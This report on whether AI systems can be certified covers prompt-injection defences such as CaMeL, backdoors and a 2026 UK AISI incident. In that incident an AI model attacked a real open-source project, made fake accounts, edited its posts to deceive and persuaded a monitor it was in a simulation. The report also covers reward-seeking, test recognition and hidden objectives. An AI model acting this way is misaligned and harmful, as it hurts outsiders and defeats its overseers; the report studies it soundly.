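Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic attacker or inspector to solve. The first result applies to any classifier, but only if the inspector cannot look inside it. The second holds even when the inspector can see everything, but it covers only particular algorithms, which are not the ones behind large language models. The paper also does not show that every back door is undetectable, and a clumsy one might be easy to find.

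A certifier therefore cannot, in general, rule out tampering by examining the finished model. This makes evidence about how the developer made the model more valuable, such as where each dataset came from, who could change it, and who ran the training. An auditor could even supply the random numbers and repeat the training, which is affordable for a small classifier but not for a large language model. The draft European standard prEN 18282 also calls for measures against poisoning, but confirming that a company took such measures does not prove that nobody got past them.

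### A design that does not rely on the model

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Some researchers therefore assume that attackers will fool any model that reads their text, and design the rest of the system to limit the damage.

The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A privileged model makes the plan and never reads outside material. A quarantined model reads the outside material but cannot use any tools. An ordinary program called the interpreter carries out the plan. In the bank's agent, this could work as follows:

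1. An employee gives a trusted instruction, such as "Pay today's invoices from our regular suppliers."
2. Before anything opens an email, the privileged model writes the plan as a short program. The program takes the supplier's name and the amount from each invoice, looks up the supplier's account number in the bank's records, and makes the payment.
3. The interpreter runs this program. It gives each email to the quarantined model, which returns only a name and an amount.
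4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each payment, the interpreter applies the bank's policies to the labels. One policy requires the account number to come from the bank's records.

Suppose a fraudster's invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account. The instruction may manipulate the quarantined model, but that model can't add steps to the plan, and the account number doesn't come from it. Even if the privileged model wrote a bad plan that took the account number from the email, the policy would block the payment. The interpreter can also use the labels to protect confidential data, for example by blocking an email that would send a customer's balance to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

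The bank can now claim that no email can make the agent pay an account outside its records. This guarantee is much stronger than the robustness certificates that Cullen and colleagues criticise, which cover only inputs close to a given one. To check the claim, a certifier has to examine the interpreter, the policy and how the bank maintains its records, but doesn't have to predict how either model will respond.

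### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks while keeping its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

The policy would inconvenience the bank mainly when an email should change what happens. If one email in a thousand announces a genuine change of account, the policy would block about ten payments a day until an employee had contacted the supplier, which is a sensible precaution anyway. The policy suits an instruction such as "do whatever the attached letter asks" less well, because the plan then depends on the untrusted letter.

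Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance under CaMeL. They normally look at the screen after every click to decide what to do next, but CaMeL's planner must not see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every branch in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

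### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL guarantees which steps the agent can take, but the values used in those steps may still be wrong. A supplier could mislead the quarantined model into reading £900 as £9,000, and the agent would overpay the right account. The bank could add a policy that compares each amount with the original order. Policies like this are hard to write for an agent that clicks on a screen, because the same click can close a notice or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues found that attackers could still steer their agent into a harmful branch of its plan by misleading the model that reads the screen.

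The interpreter can also lose track of where a value came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from CaMeL. Suppose a plan starts with "urgent = no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email says so. If the email doesn't, the value stays at "no" and gets no label, even though it now reveals something about the email. Garby and colleagues conclude that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar system, offers a sound guarantee for agents that can write arbitrary programs. CaMeL writes its plans in Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that several features of the language make them difficult to analyse beforehand. A certifier would have to check that the restricted version of the language closes these gaps.

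CaMeL's policies also apply to only one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the complete plan before the agent acts. Their program turns the plan into a diagram of possible steps and checks it against rules such as "confirm the computer's identity before disconnecting it". If the plan breaks a rule, the program returns an example of the violation, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

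CaMeL trusts the user's instruction and the output of some tools, so it does not protect against a dishonest employee or a criminal who has already changed the supplier records.

### How security products get their certificates

Laboratories have long certified security products that nobody can prove secure. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard also known as ISO/IEC 15408, the manufacturer states which threats its product counters and what it assumes about the surroundings. The laboratory examines the design, looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. It then gives each possible attack points for the effort it requires. Here is how the general scale would apply to two invented attacks:

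| What the attack needs | Redirecting a payment by prompt injection | Extracting a key from an encryption device |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to two months: 7 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Access to the target | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 5 | 24 |

To pass at the lowest level, a product must have no weakness that an attack scoring fewer than 10 points could exploit. At the highest level, the threshold is 25 points. The encryption device would pass at the second-highest level, while the agent would fail at every level.

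Other schemes fix the effort in advance. In France's CSPN scheme, evaluators normally have 25 person-days to examine and attack a product, plus ten if it uses cryptography. A buyer can understand what such a certificate means, although a criminal gang could spend much longer on an attack.

Certified products sometimes fail. In 2017, researchers discovered that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon, certified at a high level under the Common Criteria, had been generating weak encryption keys. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. A rating covers the attacks that evaluators found or could imagine at the time, so the failure does not necessarily mean that the laboratories were careless.

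### Is "resisted this much effort" the most a certificate can say?

Nasr and colleagues are sceptical of defences that merely take effort to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within 24 hours is not secure in the way cryptography is. That is true, but the bank may not need that kind of security. Most fraudsters want to make a profit, so a defence can work by making fraud too expensive.

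The required level of resistance can be surprisingly high. Suppose an attempt costs the fraudster 20p and a success brings in £5,000. The fraudster profits on average if more than one attempt in 25,000 succeeds, a rate far below the 0.1% for Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark. If one successful email also works at 99 other banks, finding it is worth £500,000, and the threshold falls to one in 2.5 million. An effort rating for a widely used model should therefore account for what an attacker could gain from all its users combined.

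Effort ratings are also less stable for AI models than for chips. A laboratory can study a chip's design and judge which attacks are plausible, but it can learn very little from a model's weights about which messages will manipulate the model. Attackers can automate the search for such messages, so a better search program can quickly make a rating obsolete.

An accurate certificate for the model's own behaviour might state that three experts who knew its defences tried 20,000 times over 30 working days to obtain another customer's data from a named version, with its filters and fallback model in place, and never succeeded. The certificate would need an early expiry date, and the certifier would have to be able to withdraw it if somebody published a successful attack. By the rule of three, the success rate for attempts like these would be below 0.015% with 95% confidence, but cleverer attackers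 might succeed more often.

A certificate can include a stronger claim when ordinary software enforces a rule. For example, "No email can make the agent pay an account outside the bank's records" covers every attacker who can only send email, however hard they try, provided that the software is correct and the records are sound.

Even a statement about effort is nearly useless for a well-hidden back door. If experts cannot find a back door in 30 days when there is one, their failure to find one is almost no evidence that the model has none. The certifier can still report who supplied the data and who controlled the training, and the bank can restrict payments with software that does not depend on the model.

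## Can the absence of unintended misbehaviour be certified?

Software that blocks payments to unknown accounts protects the bank whether a fraudster or the agent picks the wrong account. It would not have stopped the agent from splitting the £12,000 invoice, because both payments went to the right supplier. To rule out such surprises, the bank needs a broader claim, such as "Release 4.2 of the agent does nothing that the bank would object to."

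Nobody can list in advance everything the bank would object to. Even for an act on the list, certifiers would have to claim that the agent never does it in any situation, while testers can try only the situations they set up. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers this kind of testing much harder than testing what a model can do. One successful break-in shows that a model can break into a computer, but a thousand runs of good behaviour do not show that it will always behave well. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real money.

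### Can a general rule replace the list?

Instead of using a list, a certifier could adopt a general rule and have a judge apply it to transcripts, which record what the agent read, wrote and did. Developers already use language models as judges, since people cannot read millions of transcripts. But the judge has to know what the bank would object to. Two payments of £6,000 to a regular supplier look harmless to anyone who doesn't know why the bank has an approval limit.

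UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it was given. The bank's agent kept to every limit as written but did not act as intended. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many serious failures of complex systems arise from unexpected interactions among components that each meet their requirements. Here the agent, the payment software and the approval rule all worked, so a certifier who checked them separately would have found nothing wrong.

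The word "unintended" also covers several problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of leading developers, puts systems that pursue the wrong goal in the same category as systems that perform unreliably. An unreliable agent makes mistakes more or less at random, so a measured error rate is informative. An agent with the wrong goal misbehaves wherever that goal conflicts with what the bank wants, and the tests may not include such a conflict.

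### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people argue that mathematics has already ruled out such certification. In 1953, Henry Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever sends money to the wrong account. Under the theorem, if some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no checker can correctly determine whether every possible program has it.

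No checker can always tell whether a program will pay a wrong account. Suppose one could. For any program P that makes no payments, we could write a new program that runs P and then sends £1 to a wrong account. The new program makes this payment only if P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes or runs for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

Rice's theorem does not rule out proving that one particular program is safe, and it concerns programs with unlimited time and memory. A neural network with fixed weights reads a limited amount of text and performs a limited number of calculations, so a checker could in principle try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for a million of them, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs. No computer could try them all, but a proof might cover them without testing each one. An agent that can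 keep notes of any length is closer to the programs in the theorem, though the bank can limit the length of its notes and the number of steps it takes.

In practice, the theorem matters less than the lack of an exact definition of misbehaviour, without which there is nothing to prove.

### A cybersecurity test that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

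According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in ten runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the real target might use. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

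The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and UK AISI noticed only on 28 July, when a general security alarm detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

UK AISI identified several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear impossible to solve by permitted means. Nobody had told the agents not to attack outsiders, because the instruction had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

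The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that internet access was on and the filters were off. That set-up made the attacks possible but does not fully explain them, since the other five models completed 44 runs without doing anything similar.

### Did the model think its targets were fictional?

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it might have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for UK AISI. On long tasks, an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was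 a real person with no connection to the exercise. When Mythos 5 resumed the task, another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the internet.

The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued attacking, or preparing to attack, in every run. Yet with only about four in place, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section that told it "DO NOT ATTACK" greatly reduced the attacks, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

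When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many real programmers do. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. All the invalid reasons Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it was probably directed at completing the task, though they acknowledge this is hard to establish.

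In September 2026, Anthropic reported similar behaviour in an assessment of four other incidents. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. When Anthropic showed individual outputs from that environment to fresh copies of the model, the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. In this case, Mythos 5 stopped once the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had initially accepted the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation, and now thinks it should not have relied on that alone.

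### Are newer models better behaved?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios that tempted models into a similar attack. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it held back:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
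| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5's zero is more reassuring than GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw no workable way to attack, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack was wrong or out of scope. By the rule of three, 300 clean runs would put its attack rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But those runs covered 100 scenarios three times each, and if the repeats added no new information, the limit would be 3%.

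The newer Claude models also mentioned more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether its successors have better intentions or are better at recognising tests. By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than by its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. But GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results were fabricated, so it may behave differently on the real internet.

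### What could a certifier have attested beforehand?

Suppose a certifier had examined Mythos 5 in June 2026, when Anthropic first deployed it. A lack of statistical power would not have been the problem. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs at UK AISI, so 13 runs of the same exercise would have had about a 95% chance of revealing it. (This is a rough figure, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.)

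Anthropic says that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They missed it because nobody had thought of running a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. A certifier would probably have omitted such a test too.

An accurate certificate would have listed the behaviours tested and stated that the results applied to a particular version in ordinary use with its filters on. UK AISI's exercise was run with the filters off, so it would have been outside the certificate's scope, and the certificate would not have helped the maintainer.

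The certifier could have assessed a stronger claim about the test environment, that no program in it can send data to an address outside the approved list. Ordinary network software can enforce this restriction whatever the model does. UK AISI had chosen to leave the internet open, so the certifier would have had to refuse the certificate, and the refusal might have been a useful warning.

### How training can reward the wrong thing

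Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a developer trains the bank's agent to clear ten invoices by evening, and the grader gives one point for each invoice cleared. An agent that leaves the £12,000 invoice for the manager scores nine, while one that splits it scores ten. If the grader doesn't check for splitting, training will favour it.

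The agent might also learn, more generally, to do whatever the grader rewards. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves the same as a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to distinguish models that follow their developers from models that seek reward. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other was taught that the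 grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. A model that follows its developers should be more honest in the first case, and a model that seeks reward should be more honest in the second.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
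|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore honest mainly when it predicted honesty would score well. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests. The average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

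The o3 versions were unfinished models without safety training, and the tests mostly involved coding, so these figures do not apply to the products people use. The result still matters to certifiers because a certification test also scores the model, and a reward-seeking model might pass it and then behave differently when it is not being scored.

It is unclear whether reward-seeking caused the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that allowed the model to finish its tasks, but they had no access to the training details. Anthropic, which had access, found examples of biased reasoning in its training transcripts, but these examples did not become more frequent as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause.

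### When a model recognises the test

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate will be zero however many tests the certifier runs.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so the test can exaggerate the danger. But models can also mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model appeared to believe it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They therefore advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model says that nothing is real.

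Anthropic checks both its models' internals and their outputs for signs that they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this recognition appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. A certifier would need to know the size and direction of the change to correct the measured rate of misbehaviour.

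Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, perhaps by starting from records of real use. They can also suppress the signals inside a model that seem to represent being tested and see whether the model behaves worse. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased somewhat. The method is limited by how well researchers can find the right signals.

### Searching for a planted flaw

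Researchers can test auditors by giving them a model with a known flaw without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective, all with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only ask the model questions, which is often all that an outside assessor can do.

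Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI auditing agent. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled findings from many attempts.

At these rates, a clean audit is only modest evidence that a model has no hidden flaw. Suppose that before the audit, the certifier thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. If the auditors would find such a flaw 42% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 6%. If they would find it 75% of the time, the chance falls to about 2.7%, but four teams are too few to establish that rate. Auditors also have to examine some models without planted flaws to show how often they raise false alarms. A flaw that arises naturally during training may be harder to find than a planted one.

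### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple detector that reads the numbers inside a model while it works. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested probes for deception on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary replies, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies in their tests. The researchers did not consider this good enough for a robust defence.

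At 10,000 emails a day, a 1% false alarm rate would give the bank 100 false alarms daily. If the agent were deceptive in one of every 100,000 emails, a clerk would have to check about 1,000 false alarms for each real case.

A probe can reveal what a model does not write down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. But a deception probe might miss a model that has reasoned its way into believing that its targets are fictional. Anthropic found only weak internal evidence that Mythos 5 doubted its own statements during the PyPI incident.

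### Monitoring the model in use

Monitoring can catch misbehaviour that nobody tested for, and it doesn't require a realistic simulation because the model is doing real work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. For Mythos Preview, an earlier model, the most worrying behaviour appeared only during monitored use within Anthropic. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in the summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring.

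Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught three of its own incidents. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught this sort of behaviour reliably, and Claude Fable 5's filters against hacking would have blocked all three incidents. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in some of its products would have blocked two. However, monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation led them to the same conclusion.

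Searching through old records is also unreliable. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed some from runs later found to have had internet access, and so missed a fourth incident. A broader search covered 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for a second review, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A bank could search on this scale only if software did nearly all the reading, and the search would find misbehaviour only after the agent had acted.

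### Certifying only named acts

Some people conclude that certifiers should attest only to specific acts in defined settings, because misbehaviour in general cannot be counted in a repeatable way. Testers can, for example, count how often a model tries to deliver malicious code in 100 specified scenarios, and another laboratory can repeat the count.

Critics can object that the list always lags behind the models. Anthropic added a test exercise with no permitted solution only after the incidents. Supporters can reply that engineers in other fields also learn from accidents, and that a well-chosen limit covers many acts that nobody has listed. A closed network, for example, would have stopped fake accounts, malicious packages and anything else that needed the internet.

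This is a good answer for an agent that can do its job inside tight limits. It is less convincing for a general assistant, which is useful because it can write to people, install software and spend money. Each of those permissions allows many kinds of harm, and a more capable model will find more of them.

### Building a safety case

A safety case can cover misbehaviour that nobody has named, because it also addresses what the model can do and what would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument about misaligned models. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. Other industries accept this kind of argument when no single test is sufficient.

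Suppose an assessor estimates a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency that the audits missed, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail to contain it. If the two are independent, the combined risk is 0.2%. But a tendency that the auditors missed may get past the monitors for the same reason. If the safeguards fail half the time in such cases, the combined risk is 1%. Mythos 5 succeeded in persuading a monitor, which suggests that such links can arise in practice.

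Anthropic's argument also includes the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the company has not overlooked an important way for things to go wrong. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Critics can see this as evidence that Anthropic was too confident in its earlier argument. Defenders can reply that a safety case should change with the evidence, and that an explicit argument lets readers see which claim to revise.

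Both points seem right, but the high threshold matters to a buyer, because an agent could split invoices every week even if the argument that a catastrophe is unlikely is correct. Anthropic also wrote the case about its own models, so it is a declaration, not a certificate. An independent body could certify that the argument meets a standard for safety cases, as assessors do for driverless cars, but it could not certify that the conclusion is true.

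### Is any claim about the most capable models premature?

The most sceptical position is that no current method supports a claim about how highly capable models will behave. Bloomfield and Rushby define assurance as a rationally justified claim that failures will stay within some bound. They doubt that anyone yet understands neural networks well enough to make such claims for critical uses, so they welcome work that makes AI more reliable but do not count it as assurance.

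Better models may also make the existing evidence less reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. An even more capable model might recognise every test and not mention it. Brundage and colleagues want audits of leading developers to begin now, but accept that their two highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible.

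Researchers have learned a great deal about today's models by reading their reasoning. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task. This is real evidence, but it may not last as models improve. The UK incident is less reassuring because Mythos 5 edited its posts to mislead the people it was targeting.

Certifiers can still attest to limits that ordinary software enforces, such as a cap on payments. These limits work whatever the model is trying to do, as long as it can't change or get around them. If a model is very good at breaking into computers, whether a limit will hold depends partly on what the model can do.

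## What do today's AI product certificates and audits establish?

Certifiers already sell assessments that look at an AI system as well as the company behind it. The testing and certification company TÜV AUSTRIA describes its TRUSTED AI scheme as the world's first for machine learning. In October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched schemes for biometric systems, language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also lists certification for AI agents under AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm that arranges insurance for such agents. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, an unrelated body also abbreviated BSI, has drafted an audit framework called A5, which the security consultancy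 usd summarises in *A5* (2026).

| | TRUSTED AI (TÜV Austria) | Language-model assessment (British Standards Institution) | AIUC-1 (AIUC) | A5 draft (German Federal Office for Information Security) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One application that uses supervised learning | A language model that the customer has adapted | An AI agent and the controls around it | AI systems of any kind |
| Properties | Performance, robustness, protection against manipulation, ethics, data protection | Accuracy, relevance, safety and reliability of outputs | Safety, security, reliability, operational controls | General trustworthiness |
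| Who tests | TÜV Austria | British Standards Institution | Independent auditors and testers | An auditor following ISAE 3000 |
| Thresholds | Set for each application according to risk | "Defined, measurable criteria"; figures not given | Not given | Not given |
| Validity | Three years, with yearly audits | Not given | One year, with tests every three months (2025 version) | Not given |
| Published | Method and common faults, but no pass marks | General description of the service | The standard's requirements | Draft criteria, in German |

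"Not given" means only that the information is missing from the scheme's public description or, for A5, from usd's summary. Customers may well receive the figures under contract, but their own users would still have to ask for them.

### How TÜV Austria sets a pass mark

TÜV Austria has explained its method in the most detail. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes three requirements. The developer must define the application domain precisely enough for someone else to draw a random sample from it. The developer must then derive minimum performance levels from the system's purpose, the law and a risk analysis. A statistical test on independent samples must confirm that the system reaches those levels.

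Suppose a developer claims that its system detects defective metal parts with 99.5% accuracy. The developer tests the system on 1,000 parts, and it gets 995 right. This result matches the claim, but at 95% confidence it supports an accuracy of only just under 99%. To support the claim at the same confidence level, the system would have to make no more than five errors on about 2,100 parts.

An accuracy score also depends on how the developer draws the test sample. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a factory paints 80% of its parts blue and 20% red. If the developer picks parts at random, a system can score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the developer picks equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the system gets at least 60% of the red parts right. A buyer who sees "80% accurate" on a certificate cannot tell which case applies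 unless the certificate also states how the developer chose the parts.

The audits have found faults that a review of policies and minutes would probably miss. Some developers had put frames from the same video into both the training data and the test data, so the test partly measured memorization. Others had trained and tested a system only on data from German-speaking countries, although they meant to sell it throughout Europe. Some test sets were too small to support a confident conclusion.

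The scheme covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known right answers. TÜV Austria could therefore certify a credit-scoring model or a skin-lesion classifier, but not the bank's payments agent. TÜV Austria says certification takes three to four months from commissioning.

The scheme has 21 test categories for "protection against external manipulation", but the examples on its website mostly concern ordinary software security, such as protected development environments and safe use of cloud services. Schweighofer and colleagues also expect developers to analyse attacks specific to AI, and count neglecting them as a common fault. They add that systems with significant security risks need a separate certificate under an established security standard. None of this shows how well a system would resist an attacker who had studied its defences.

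### Testing a system or checking its maker's figures

The British Standards Institution's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* offers independent technical testing of a model in realistic uses. Its older service, AI Performance, verifies the manufacturer's claims about performance, bias and robustness, so the two could give a buyer quite different evidence.

One customer of the older service was iVolution, which makes an AI "board member" that supplies directors with information. According to the British Standards Institution's case study, the assessors reviewed iVolution's evidence, held interviews and checked how the company had recorded its results, then issued a letter of confirmation. The case study reports that iVolution's claims are accurate but does not include the claims themselves or any performance figures.

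In a 2025 leaflet for venture capital investors, the British Standards Institution describes the letter as evidence that a company's models "have been independently tested". The work in the case study sounds more like an audit of the company's own tests. Such an audit can catch a wrong calculation or a missing record, but it covers only the situations the company chose to test. An investor should therefore ask who selected the test cases and who ran them.

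Of the schemes in the table, AIUC-1 fits the bank's agent best. Its 2025 version required outside specialists to test for harmful outputs, invented facts and unsafe use of tools at least every three months. That suits a changing product better than a yearly visit. The bank would also want to know how many attempts the testers made and how much they knew about the agent.

A5 instead follows C5, the German office's existing catalogue for cloud services, and ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than company accounts. An auditor checks the organisation's description of its system against the criteria and gives an opinion. The first A5 module is meant to apply to every technology and use, so its criteria can hardly include an error rate for medical images or a limit on successful prompt injections. The office accepted comments on the draft until 31 August 2026.

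### An emotion recogniser assesses well, with exceptions

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports a complete assessment of one system, RIOT, an art installation built around a film that changes with the viewer's apparent emotion. A camera captures the viewer's face, and a neural network classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise. The researchers used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, with questions about fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

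The original software was no longer in development, so the researchers first rebuilt its network. The rebuilt version was right 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, which means it rated all four emotions as almost equally likely. The earlier documentation had reported accuracy but not confidence, so the researchers found this weakness only when they ran the network. They could not assess fairness because the training pictures had no information about age, sex or race.

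The researchers then built a larger network, added pictures and used software to estimate each person's demographic group. They also trained the network on altered pictures, for example with dim lighting or simulated head coverings. The new network passed their minimum accuracy of 60%, but not under every condition they reported:

| Test pictures | Accuracy | At least 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.2% | Yes |
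| Female faces | 69.8% | Yes |
| Male faces | 66.2% | Yes |
| African-American faces | about 62% | Yes |
| People aged 70 and over | 45.6% | No |
| Blurred pictures | 54.9% | No |

Autischer and colleagues accepted the result for older people because they could not find more training pictures and older people were not the installation's main audience. They accepted the result for blurred pictures because the operators can control the camera. These decisions are reasonable for an art installation but would be much harder to defend for a system that assessed patients. The researchers say the age gap would have to close before certification for other uses.

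The paper does not explain why 60% was the right minimum. It also calls the gaps between demographic groups acceptable without naming a limit. Another assessor with the same measurements could therefore have failed the system.

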